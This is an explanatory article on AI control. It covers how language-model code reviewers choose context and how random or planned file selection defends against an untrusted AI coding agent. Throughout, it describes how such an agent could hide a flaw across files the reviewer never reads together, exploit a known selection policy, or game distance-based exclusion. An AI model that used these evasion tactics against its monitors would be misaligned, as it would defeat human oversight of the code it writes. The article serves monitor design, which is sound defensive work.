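# Randomized and adversarially chosen context selection for language-model code monitors

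## Why does it matter which code a reviewer sees together?

A language-model code reviewer is a program that asks a large language model to find bugs and security problems in source code. Context selection is the step that decides which code the model gets. The model can read all of a small program at once, but it reads a large one in parts and may never see all the pieces of a flaw that spans several files at the same time. The reviewer can miss accidental flaws this way, but the gap becomes a security problem when the code comes from an AI agent that is not fully trusted. If the agent can predict which files the reviewer will read together, it can spread a flaw across files that the reviewer will not read together. Randomized context selection makes this prediction harder. Adversarially chosen context selection uses a second model to look for dangerous combinations of code.

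Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace code review from the formal inspection meetings that Fagan introduced in 1976 to the pull request, which GitHub made popular after 2008. In a pull request, a developer proposes a change, colleagues read and discuss it, and someone approves it before it joins the main codebase. They argue that coding assistants have made review a bottleneck by producing code faster than people can read it. Models now do much of the first reading. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, start from the premise that nobody can assume code-writing systems are trustworthy or correct. Their automatic reviewer reads every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic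 review of Linux kernel changes)* announced a similar service in March 2026, which reads every patch sent to the Linux kernel's main mailing list.

### How a review runs

Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service for projects on GitHub, follows the usual sequence. A review starts when someone opens a pull request, pushes a new version of it or asks for a review in a comment. Several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then removes false positives by checking the candidate problems against the code's behaviour, and the service posts the rest as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with the same outline, in which a coordinating model manages up to seven specialist reviewers. That system completed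 131,246 reviews in its first 30 days.

In such systems, the *author* is the untrusted AI agent that writes or changes the code, and the *reviewer* is the language model that reads code and reports flaws. A codebase consists of *n* *units*, such as files or functions, which the system selects whole. The *context* is the set of units that the reviewer sees in one review, and the *window size*, *m*, is the number of units in it. The *selection policy* is the rule that fills the context. When the rule involves chance, each context it produces is a *draw*. In most working systems a change triggers the review, so they do *anchored review*, in which the context always includes the changed unit and the policy selects only the other units.

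### Why not read the whole codebase?

Large codebases do not fit in a language model's input. Version 7.2 of the Linux kernel has over 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 430 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a few characters, and is the unit that models process and providers charge for). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, so reading the kernel once would fill the model's input more than 460 times. Even at the lower price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens, one reading would cost about $3,400, and a busy project would pay that for every change.

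Ordinary projects are far smaller but still tend to overflow a model's context window. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, collected 308 snapshots of real repositories, which average about 1,270 files each. If each file averaged 3,000 tokens, a snapshot of that size would contain about 3.8 million tokens. Even a codebase that fits may be better read in parts, because models lose accuracy as their input grows.

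### Flaws that no single file shows

A *cross-unit flaw* is one that a reviewer can recognise only by seeing *k* particular units of code together. For example, a theatre's booking program might have a flaw with *k* = 2. One file reads the number of seats from a web form and passes it on unchecked, with a comment that the payment file rejects anything below one. The payment file multiplies seats by price and charges the card, with a comment that the form has already checked the number. Each file looks reasonable to a reviewer who takes the other on trust. A reviewer who reads both can see that neither checks the number, so an order for minus two seats pays the customer.

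Such flaws also arise by accident. *VULPO* (2025) describes one from the Linux kernel, in which a function called a helper to get a piece of text and used the result without checking that it had received anything. The helper's signature doesn't show that it can return nothing. It can do so because it calls a second helper, which returns nothing when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently judged such code safe when it was given only the first function, but identified the defect when it was also given both helpers. A larger model might have learned about these helpers in training, but that would not help it with a company's private code.

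It is hard to say how common cross-unit flaws are. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers label 1,505 valid review comments on 200 pull requests by how much code a reader would need to make them. Half needed only the changed lines, about a third needed the rest of the file, and 233, or 15%, needed material from the wider repository. That last label is looser than the definition above. Five models that received no code beyond the change still made between 18% and 43% of those 233 comments, perhaps because the label also covers comments that depend on the pull request's description, which every model had. The 15% is therefore better read as the share of problems where wider context ought to help, since some of them can be found without it.

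### The usual ways of choosing context

The simplest policy gives the reviewer little more than the changed lines. A diff, the standard format for a change, includes only three unchanged lines on either side by default, as *LAURA* (2025) points out. Trębacz and colleagues found that reviewing only the diff was fastest but often missed how a change interacts with the code it depends on. Once their GPT-5 reviewer could open the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

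A second policy selects code by following the call graph, the map of which functions call which. Under this policy, the reviewer would have seen the kernel helpers. The policy is weaker where two pieces of code affect each other without a call, such as through a configuration file or a shared database.

Text similarity is cheaper, since it needs no analysis of the program's structure. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) uses BM25, a standard formula from search engines that ranks files by the words they share with a query, and supplies the top one, three or five. Embeddings do a similar job with numerical summaries of meaning. The gain for review can be small. When Zhang and colleagues added the three best BM25 matches, the share of the 233 repository-wide comments that a model made rose for one model of the five, stayed level for another and fell by two or three percentage points for the rest. (They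 also report that BM25 cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's overall score by 31%. Their own breakdown by type of comment matches that row of results to DeepSeek-V3.2 instead, so the labels seem to have slipped.)

Finally, the reviewer can search for itself, opening files and following leads, which lets it react to what it finds. Most current products work this way. Qin and Xie gave coding agents 287 real tasks for which they knew which files mattered. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini opened none of those files in 35% of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, opened none in 27% to 29%. Newer models may do better. *ContextBench* (2026) compared five agents built on GPT-5 and found that those with more elaborate machinery around the model did not necessarily choose better context than a basic one.

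One of Qin and Xie's tests is close to anchored review: each method receives an edit and must find the other files that the edit affects. Across 58 cases, the best method's first 20 suggestions contained 71% of the affected files on average. Combining methods helps because they miss different files. Together, Codex with GPT-5.4 and the top 20 suggestions of a good embedding model reached at least one needed file in about 90% of the 287 tasks, while neither reached 80% alone.

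These results all come from code written without intent to deceive, where related files tend to share names, calls or vocabulary. Every one of the policies depends on such links, and an author who wanted to keep a reviewer from seeing two units together would have reason to avoid creating any. None of these benchmarks includes such an author. Even for accidental vulnerabilities, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) notes a lack of research on how to select context from other functions.

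### What a fixed policy leaves out

Suppose a codebase has 361 units of 3,000 tokens each, and the reviewer reads 19 at a time. The whole codebase is 1.083 million tokens, which exceeds GPT-6 Astra's input limit, but a context of 19 units is 57,000 tokens and fits easily. Because 361 is 19 times 19, a system can divide the units into 19 groups of 19 and read every unit exactly once.

This is thorough for flaws inside a single unit, but it puts few pairs of units in the same context. The 361 units form 64,980 pairs. Each group contains 171 pairs, so the 19 groups cover 3,249, or 5%. Repeating the same 19 reviews next week covers no new pairs. Anchored review has the same problem. The changed unit has 360 possible companions and the context has room for 18, so a fixed rule leaves out the same 342 every time.

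Real context-selection policies favour units that look related, and for accidental bugs those are the pairs most worth reading together. But any fixed set of contexts covers a fixed set of pairs, which is a small share of the total when the window is small. The share is smaller still for larger combinations, because a single context has to contain all *k* units. An honest programmer has no reason to place a mistake in an uncovered combination, but a malicious author who knows the policy does, and needs only one that suits their purpose.

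There are three defences. Random sampling fills some or all of the context at random, so units with no visible connection are sometimes reviewed together, and the code's author cannot predict which. A *searcher*, a second model, searches the codebase for the combinations most worth reviewing together. A *coverage floor* can back it up by guaranteeing every combination a minimum chance of review, whatever the searcher selects. Repeated review runs the reviewer several times with different contexts, so a combination missing from one may appear in another. Each extra run costs money and adds another chance of a false alarm. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that one review reports a flaw in clean code.

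The evidence for random sampling of code is indirect. The studies above measure how well a system finds code relevant to an honest task, and none of them tests whether a reviewer catches a planted flaw when shown distant units grouped at random. The closest evidence is a small pilot by Qin and Xie, who started a Codex agent on 45 tasks with randomly chosen files that they knew to be unneeded. The share of tasks in which the agent reached at least one needed file rose from 51% to 73%. The random files could not contain what the agent was looking for, and its tool calls more than doubled, so the most likely cause is that it searched harder. With one run per task, the result is at most a hint that irrelevant code need not make a reviewer worse.

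### Two factors in every detection

Whatever the policy, catching a cross-unit flaw takes two things. All *k* units have to land in the same context, and the reviewer then has to notice what is wrong. The chance of the first is the *co-occurrence probability*. The chance of the second, given the first, is the *recognition rate*, *q*. For a single review:

chance of detection = co-occurrence probability × *q*

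The formula holds because, by definition, a reviewer can recognise a cross-unit flaw only when all *k* units are in its context. With a co-occurrence probability of 5% and a recognition rate of 60%, a review catches the flaw 3% of the time. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 5%. When the co-occurrence probability is zero, as it is for most pairs under the fixed grouping above, a better model does not raise the detection rate.

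The second factor, *q*, can also be low. In Qin and Xie's data, the lines that mattered typically made up under 5% of their file, with a median of 27 lines, so a reviewer shown the right file must still find them among many others. The value of *q* also depends on what else is in the window, so a policy chosen to raise the first factor can lower the second. The formula leaves out lucky guesses. A reviewer that sees only the booking program's payment file might ask whether the form really checks the number, and a suspicious enough reviewer would catch some flaws this way.

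## How often does random sampling bring the right files together?

If a system fills the context uniformly at random, every set of *m* units is equally likely to be chosen, so the co-occurrence probability depends only on *n*, *m* and *k*. It is the same for two files in one folder as for two files in unrelated parts of the program. An author therefore can't lower it by moving the pieces of a flaw further apart, only by splitting the flaw into more pieces.

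### One draw and many draws

Write C(*n*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* units out of *n*, which is the number of possible contexts. A context that contains the whole flaw has *m* − *k* places left, and the other *n* − *k* units can fill them in C(*n* − *k*, *m* − *k*) ways. For a single draw, then:

co-occurrence probability = C(*n* − *k*, *m* − *k*) / C(*n*, *m*)

Adding the units one at a time gives the same number. In the codebase of 361 units with a window of 19, the first unit of the flaw is in the context with probability 19/361, or 1/19. That leaves 18 places for the other 360 units, so the second is also included with probability 18/360, or 1/20. The probability that both appear is therefore 1/380. A third unit is included with probability 17/359, so the chance of getting all three is about 1 in 8,025. For four units, it is about 1 in 180,000. Survey statisticians use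 the same formula for the chance that a sample includes several given members of a population. *Low-Order Inclusion Probabilities Do Not Determine Asymptotic Normality* (Chen, 2026) gives it in the equivalent form C(*m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If *p* is the probability that a given set of units appears together in one draw, the probability that it does so at least once in *R* independent draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*. After 380 draws, a given pair has appeared together once on average, but the probability that it has appeared at all is only 63%, because some pairs appear several times and others never. Reaching 95% takes 1,137 draws, in which the reviewer reads as much code as in 60 passes over the whole codebase. A triple needs about 24,000 draws to reach the same probability. These figures are for one particular combination. Across all pairs, it takes about 4,200 draws before the expected number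 that have never appeared together falls below one.

Doubling the window from 19 to 38 units raises the chance that a draw contains both files of a pair about fourfold, to 1 in 92, so 276 draws give a 95% chance of including them together at least once. The reviewer reads about half as much code in total to reach the same chance as with the smaller window, though it may recognise less in a longer context.

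Many real projects are close to the example in size. For *PROBE*, a benchmark of bug-finding agents, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 20 repositories, which have up to 200,000 lines and an average of 223 files each. With a window of 19 files, a given pair of files in an average-sized project appears together in one draw in 145. In the largest repository, which has 657 files, this falls to one in 1,260. The formula also treats all units as equally long. A file that fills the window alone can never appear with another, so a system would have to split such files into functions before sampling.

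### Planning the contexts instead

Random sampling is inefficient because it repeats pairs of files that have already appeared together. Each context holds 171 pairs, so 380 contexts with no repeated pairs would cover all 64,980 pairs in the codebase.

Such a plan exists here because 361 is the square of 19, a prime number. Each unit gets its own label (*x*, *y*), with *x* and *y* from 0 to 18. For every choice of *s* and *b* from 0 to 18, one context holds the 19 units whose labels satisfy *y* = *sx* + *b* modulo 19, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 18. This gives 361 contexts. Another 19 contexts each hold the units that share a value of *x*. Two units with different values of *x* determine *s* and *b*, just as two points determine a line. For example, the units labelled (2, 5) and (7, 1) meet only in the context with *s* = 3 and *b* = 18.

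Mathematicians call this arrangement an affine plane of order 19. Its contexts fall into 20 sets of 19, and each set contains every unit once, so a system can run the plan as 20 complete passes over the codebase. A theorem by Haemers, included in Gordon and Stinson's survey *Coverings*, implies that any schedule of complete passes needs at least 20 to cover every pair.

The plan is a covering design, which *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines as a family of equal-sized sets chosen so that every combination of a given size appears in at least one of them. The combination that matters is therefore covered even if no one knows which it is. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) uses covering designs for the same reason in a different field. Its method computes a statistic on overlapping subsets of a private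 dataset, chosen so that whichever few records are corrupt, at least one subset contains none of them.

The Schönheim bound gives a minimum size for any covering design. In the example, each unit has to meet 360 others, and a context has room for 18 of them, so each unit must appear in at least 20 contexts. The 361 units then take up 7,220 places, which fill 380 contexts of 19. In general, covering all pairs takes at least

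⌈ (*n* / *m*) × ⌈ (*n* − 1) / (*m* − 1) ⌉ ⌉

contexts, where the brackets mean rounding up. The affine plane meets this bound exactly. For triples the argument has one more step. Each pair has to meet 359 other units, 17 at a time, which takes at least 22 contexts. Each unit then needs 440 contexts and the whole codebase needs 8,360. A plan can come close to that figure if the window is one unit larger. A related structure, the inversive plane, arranges 362 units in 6,878 contexts of 20 so that every triple meets exactly once.

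Few codebases have exactly 361 units, but a system can often adapt a plan from a nearby size. For 350 units, it can use the plan for 361 and leave eleven labels empty. That takes 380 contexts, while the Schönheim lower bound is 369. The online collection *Covering Designs* lists the best known plans for fewer than 100 units and windows of up to 25. The site is due to close in 2026, but the *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026) preserves its designs. The number of contexts grows quickly with *k*. For 32 units in windows of eight, the plans that Gordon and Stinson list take 20 contexts to cover every pair, 106 for every triple, 620 for every set of four and 4,820 for every set of five.

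Working systems tend to plan for single files rather than pairs. Paina and colleagues split each repository into fixed groups of files for their agents, mostly by directory and with up to 60,000 tokens per group. This made 740 groups from 4,468 files. Agents auditing a whole repository at once found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and the grouping raised this about tenfold. But the groups average six files, so in a repository of average size they would bring together only about 2% of file pairs. The agents could also open other files, and their instructions included snippets of the functions on either side of a call, so the true figure is higher for pairs with a visible connection.

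### Hiding the plan with a secret shuffle

A system may not be able to run all 380 contexts. If it runs only *B* of them and the author knows which, the author can choose a pair of units that appears together only in one of the others, as with any fixed policy. The system can prevent this by randomly assigning units to labels before it starts and keeping the assignment secret. Each pair of labels belongs to exactly one context, and a given pair of units is equally likely to receive any pair of labels. The partial sweep therefore has a *B*/380 chance of covering that pair, wherever the author put the two units.

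With 190 contexts, a shuffled plan covers a given pair of files with probability 50%, against 39% for independent draws. With 19 contexts, the probabilities are 5% and 4.9%, because independent draws rarely repeat a pair when there are so few of them. Planning is therefore worthwhile mainly for a system that can run a large part of the full sweep.

For triples, a full sweep of the affine plane adds very little over independent draws. The plane covers every pair but only 4.7% of triples, those whose three labels lie on one line. With a secret shuffle, a sweep therefore has a 4.7% chance of covering a given triple, against 4.6% for 380 independent draws. If the labels were public, the other 95% of triples would never appear together, however often the system repeated the sweep, and an author would only need to choose one of them. According to a theorem in Chen's paper, when a design contains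 every set of *t* units equally often, a context picked from it at random has the same co-occurrence probabilities as a uniform draw for combinations of up to *t* units. For larger combinations the probabilities can differ, as they do for triples here. A system that uses a pair design should therefore make a new shuffle before every sweep, so that different triples appear together each time.

### Starting from the changed unit

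Anchored review always includes the changed unit in the context, so a pair or triple containing that unit is 19 times more likely to appear together than in a uniform draw. For a pair, the chance is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 18/360, or 1 in 20. For a triple, it is (18 × 17)/(360 × 359), or about 1 in 422.

| Units in the flaw (*k*) | Uniform draw | Uniform draws for 95% | Anchored draw | Anchored draws for 95% |
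|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 380 | 1,137 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,025 | about 24,000 | 1 in 422 | 1,264 |
| 4 | 1 in 180,000 | about 538,000 | 1 in 9,450 | about 28,300 |

Planning the contexts helps here too, and it doesn't require geometry. The system divides the other 360 units into 20 groups of 18 and reviews the changed unit with each group. Those 20 contexts cover every pair that includes the changed unit, while 20 random draws cover a given such pair with probability 64%. If the system can review only some of the groups, it can form them at random and review *B* of them, which covers a given such pair with probability *B*/20. Covering every triple that includes the changed unit takes at least 440 contexts, by the same counting argument that gives the Schönheim bound.

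Anchoring helps when an author builds a flaw in stages. Suppose the booking program's author changes the web form in March and the payment file in June. The March change creates no flaw, because the payment file still checks the number of seats. The June change completes the flaw, so the review of that change is anchored on one of the flaw's two units. The same is true of larger flaws, because the other units are already in the codebase when the author changes the last one. If the last change touches two units of a triple and the system anchors on both, random sampling only has to add the third, which it does with probability 17/359, or about 1 in 21.

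The improvement depends on every change getting a review. If a flaw was in the code before reviews began, or an earlier review missed it, it gets an anchored review only when someone next edits one of its units. An author could place both halves of a flaw in files that people seldom edit. Uniform draws over the whole codebase would still reach those files, at the lower rate.

### Favouring distant files

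Some of the pairs that uniform sampling brings together are files in the same directory, which an ordinary reviewer often reads together anyway. Favoring distant pairs could help only slightly, because every context contains the same number of pairs under any policy, so the average co-occurrence probability over all pairs is always 1 in 380. A policy can raise the probability for some pairs only by lowering it for others, so uniform sampling does best against an author who knows the policy and looks for the least likely pair.

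Stratified sampling divides the codebase into groups and takes a fixed number of units from each. Suppose that the 361 units sit in 19 directories of 19 and every context takes one unit from each directory. Two units in different directories then appear together with probability 1/19 × 1/19, or 1 in 361, which is about a twentieth higher than the 1 in 380 under uniform sampling. Two units in the same directory, which make up 5% of all pairs, never appear together. Stratified sampling does ensure that every context spans the whole program, which uniform sampling achieves only on average.

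The loss does not matter if the system also reads each directory as a whole, which takes 19 contexts. The affine plane combines both policies. If *x* is the number of the directory, the 19 contexts in which *x* is constant are the directories themselves, and each of the other 361 takes exactly one unit from every directory. Real directories vary in size, so a real system could only approximate this.

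Distance-weighted sampling is less likely to pick two files together the closer they are, with distance measured, for example, by the number of folders or function calls between them. Ecologists have a similar problem, since neighbouring plots tend to provide similar information. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *Two-dimensional balanced sampling plans avoiding adjacent units*, study an extreme form, in which neighbours never appear in the same sample and all other pairs appear together equally often. If such a plan kept each file apart from its 60 nearest neighbours, a sixth of the example codebase, the chance of drawing any remaining pair together would rise only from 1 in 380 to 1 in 317. The gain is small because most pairs are already distant.

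An author can also exploit the exclusion. If the system measures distance by calls, an author can add a harmless call between two files so that they count as neighbours and the random draws keep them apart. The reviewer then sees the two files together only if another policy selects both, and one based on text similarity might not. A system can limit the damage by making half of its draws uniform, which gives every pair at least a 1 in 760 chance of being selected together in each draw.

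A system could also balance its contexts on several characteristics at once, such as directory, age and programming language. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) treats stratification as a special case of this balanced sampling and describes the cube method, which balances a sample while keeping each unit's chance of selection fixed in advance. However, the chance of selecting two particular files together becomes intractable to calculate. This is a serious drawback here, because that chance determines how often the two halves of a flaw appear in the same context.

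### How many units does a flaw need?

All these figures depend heavily on *k*, and research on software testing gives some reason to expect a small *k* for accidental bugs. Testers usually can't try every combination of a program's inputs, so they want to know how many inputs have to interact to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In the NASA system, 93% of failures needed at most two conditions to trigger them, and 98% needed at most three. No failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six.

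Later figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are similar. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single condition triggered 93% of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities and that none required more than three conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this may not find every defect.

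The rule counts input conditions, while *k* counts units of code, so the rule does not apply directly to code review. The booking flaw needs only one unusual input, a negative number of seats, but a reviewer needs to see two files to recognise it. Conversely, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an example in which a failure requires both low pressure and high volume, but the faulty code is in two nested conditions that a reviewer would see together.

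*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) provides a closer measure, based on 769 vulnerabilities. In 24.3% of them, the function that needed the patch was not the one where the vulnerability took effect, and an average of 2.8 layers of calls separated the two. If the units are functions and the reviewer has to see the whole chain of calls, *k* would often be three or four. It would be smaller if the two ends of the chain were enough to reveal the problem, or if the units were files, since one file can hold several functions in the chain.

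Testers can also cover larger combinations than reviewers can. Each test sets every input, so one test of a program with 34 on–off settings exercises all 5,984 triples of settings, and 33 tests cover every on–off variation of every triple. A context in the example contains only 19 of 361 units. The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number of contexts grows roughly as (*n*/*m*)^*k*. Covering every combination of six units would take at least 109 million contexts.

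The interaction rule describes accidental mistakes, whereas a malicious author chooses *k*. Each increase of one in *k* makes a random draw more than 20 times less likely to contain the whole flaw. In one of the six studies that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compare, researchers deliberately inserted errors into an aircraft collision-avoidance program. Two conditions were enough to trigger only 53% of those errors, the lowest share in any of the studies. The researchers inserted the errors to test a method rather than to attack the program, but the result shows that deliberate faults need not follow the usual pattern.

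A larger *k* makes the author's job harder, because every piece has to look reasonable and the pieces have to keep working together while other people edit the code. The author also has to be sure that a reviewer would need to see every piece to become suspicious. If any two units of a triple are enough to arouse suspicion, a uniform draw has a 1 in 131 chance of including at least two of them. That is about 60 times the chance of including all three and nearly three times the chance of including both units of an ordinary pair. Splitting a flaw further therefore helps the author only when the partial combinations also look innocent.

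## What happens when the author knows the selection policy?

If a system samples uniformly at random, an author gains nothing by knowing the policy, because every pair of units is equally likely to appear together. Cryptographers have asked for this kind of robustness since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public, since a key is smaller and easier to replace than a whole design.

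Shannon formalized the idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), describing a cipher as a set of possible transformations, each with a probability, from which the key selects one. He assumed that the enemy knows the set and the probabilities but not the key in use. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since enemies tend to find out how a system works. A cipher with only one key has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can read the message.

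In code review, the selection policy corresponds to the cipher and the draw to the key. The author knows how the codebase is divided into units, how large the window is, how likely each context is and which model reviews the code. The only thing the author doesn't know is which context the system will draw. If the policy is fixed, only one context is possible, so the author knows that in advance too.

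It is reasonable to assume that an AI author knows the selection policy. Companies such as Cloudflare publish descriptions of their review systems. A coding agent may work in the same repository as the review software, and may run on the same model as the reviewer. An author can also learn from experience, since comments on past changes show which files the reviewer had read.

### The best guarantee a policy can give

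An author who knows the policy will choose the combination that it covers worst, so the average chance of detection is a poor measure of safety. A better one is the *guarantee*, the lowest chance of detection over all combinations of *k* units:

guarantee = minimum over all combinations of (co-occurrence probability × *q*)

Suppose for now that the reviewer recognises every flaw it sees, so *q* is 1. In the codebase of 361 units, the 19 fixed groups of 19 give an average chance of 5% over all pairs but a guarantee of zero. A secret shuffle gives every pair a 5% chance, so the average stays the same and the guarantee rises to 5%. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) draws the same distinction for algorithms in general, where randomness does not improve average performance on a given distribution of inputs but can improve performance on the worst input.

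There is a limit to how high any policy can raise the guarantee. Consider a policy that draws one context of 19 units, by whatever rule. The context always contains 171 pairs. Adding up the co-occurrence probabilities of all 64,980 pairs gives the expected number of pairs in the context, which must also be 171. The average probability is therefore

171 / 64,980 = 1/380

and the lowest probability can't be higher than the average. No policy that draws a single context can give every pair more than a 1 in 380 chance. Uniform sampling gives every pair exactly that, so it attains the limit.

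The same argument applies to flaws that span more than two units. No policy can give every combination of *k* units a probability of being selected together higher than C(*m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and uniform sampling reaches this bound for every *k*. A random draw from the 380 contexts of a published affine plane reaches it for pairs but not for larger combinations, because most triples don't appear in any of the plane's contexts.

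With *B* contexts, a system can guarantee each pair of units at most a *B*/380 chance of appearing together in a context, and the secretly shuffled affine plane achieves this. In a single anchored review, the limit is 1 in 20 for pairs that include the changed unit.

The author can also choose two units uniformly at random, which keeps the chance that they appear together to at most 1 in 380 under any policy that draws one context. Neither side can therefore improve on 1 in 380 if the other plays optimally.

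The guaranteed chance of detection is small, however. With a recognition rate of 60%, it is 1 in 633 per uniform draw for flaws that need two units and about 1 in 13,400 for flaws that need three. If a flaw needs more units than the window holds, the chance is zero under every policy. Anyone claiming a guarantee therefore has to state the largest number of units per flaw, *k*, to which it applies.

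### Flaws that do different amounts of harm

So far every flaw has counted equally, but a flaw in the payment code may do far more damage than one in the help pages. Suppose an author can place a flaw either in combination A, where it would do harm of 10, or in combination B, where it would do harm of 5. The system can run only one review, the reviewer catches every flaw it is shown, and a caught flaw does no harm.

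If the system always reviews A, the author uses B and does harm of 5. If it always reviews B, the author uses A and does harm of 10. The best fixed choice is therefore to review A, which limits the harm to 5.

If the system reviews A with probability *x* and B otherwise, the expected harm is 10(1 − *x*) from a flaw in A and 5*x* from a flaw in B. Raising *x* reduces the first and increases the second, so the worst-case expected harm is lowest when the two are equal, at *x* = 2/3. The expected harm is then 10/3 whichever combination the author uses.

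| Policy | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always review A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always review B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Review A with probability 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Tossing a fair coin does no better than always reviewing A. To reduce the worst case, the system has to review the more harmful combination with higher probability, which requires an estimate of the harms. If the estimate is wrong, the policy can do worse than a coin toss. For example, if B could also do harm of 10, the policy with *x* = 2/3 would allow expected harm of 6.67, whereas a coin toss would allow 5.

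The benefit of random selection also depends on *q*, the probability that the reviewer recognises a flaw in the code it reviews. The expected harms from a flaw in A and a flaw in B are equal when the system reviews A with probability *x* = (1 + *q*)/(3*q*), which makes the worst case 10(2 − *q*)/3. At a recognition rate of 60%, the system should review A 89% of the time, and the worst case is 4.67, slightly below the 5 that results from always reviewing A. At 50% or less, the system should always review A, because even then a flaw in A does at least as much expected harm as a flaw in B.

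### Committing to a policy first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, learns it and chooses the best reply. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two security programs that rely on this model. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to US flights. An attacker who watches the airport for months can learn how often dogs patrol each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow.

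In code review, the system commits to a policy, the author writes the code, and then the system draws a context. The author therefore knows the probabilities but not which context will be drawn. If the author could see the draw first, randomizing would lose its advantage. In the example above, the author would use whichever of A and B was not under review. Reviewing A with probability 2/3 would then allow average harm of 6.67, which is worse than always reviewing A.

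Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that placing sensors at random in a network is no better than the best fixed placement if the attacker sees the placement before choosing a route. The expected result of a random placement is then an average of the results of fixed placements, which cannot be better than the best of them. For randomization to help a code monitor, the random draw of context therefore has to stay secret, and beyond the code author's influence, until the code is final.

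Their simplest example has two routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. Wherever the defender puts the sensor, the attacker prefers to use only the other route, and the defender would then rather have the sensor there, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. A developer who regroups the files after each discovered flaw has a similar problem, because each new grouping leaves a new set of pairs of files uncovered.

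Developers may not know whether an author has learned their policy. If neither side can see the other's strategy, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions are the same. So if the author wants to do as much harm as possible, reviewing A with probability 2/3 is the right policy whether or not the author knows about it.

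Real authors may have other aims, such as stealing a particular file, so the game may not be zero-sum. For such games, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment is still a Nash strategy if any patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Airport patrols meet this condition because each covers one terminal, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. Code review doesn't meet it either, because a context of 19 units covers all 171 pairs of those units, and the system can't leave out one pair without removing a unit and losing 17 other pairs.

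In a small example of what can go wrong, a guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4. If the guard always protects targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2, which is the worst outcome for the defender. The defender's best commitment is to guard targets 3 and 4 half the time, because this makes target 1 exactly as attractive to the attacker as target 2. The defender's expected payoff is then 9.5 if the attacker chooses target 1, but −2.5 if the attacker chooses target 2.

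*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this fragility is typical. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost always either a fixed choice or a random strategy that depends on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favour. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. This is a reason to design a selection policy around the worst possible harm, since a policy that leaves some code lightly reviewed to lure the author away from something worse relies on knowing the author's motives precisely.

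### When does randomising help?

Most of the theory on random detectors comes from work on classifiers, programs that label email as spam or legitimate, or files as safe or malicious. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study a defender who has two classifiers and an attacker who can learn how they behave. If the attacker crafts one input to evade detection, the defender should choose between the classifiers with equal probability, even if one is much more accurate. The defender should typically use the better classifier every time if the attacker instead tampers with many inputs indiscriminately.

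An author who knows the selection policy can design a flaw to evade it. Accidental bugs are not designed around the policy, so a system that faces only those should use whichever policy finds the most. A system that faces both kinds of flaw has a reason to combine random sampling with a more selective method.

The gain from randomising depends on how much the options differ. In the targeted model of Vorobeychik and Li, if two classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs, an attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2 under the best policy. Randomising between two classifiers that disagree on 10% of inputs therefore stops only 5% of attacks. Accurate classifiers tend to agree, so improving them can make randomising less useful against this attacker. Code contexts differ far more, since two random contexts of 19 units share one unit on average and so have hardly any pairs in common.

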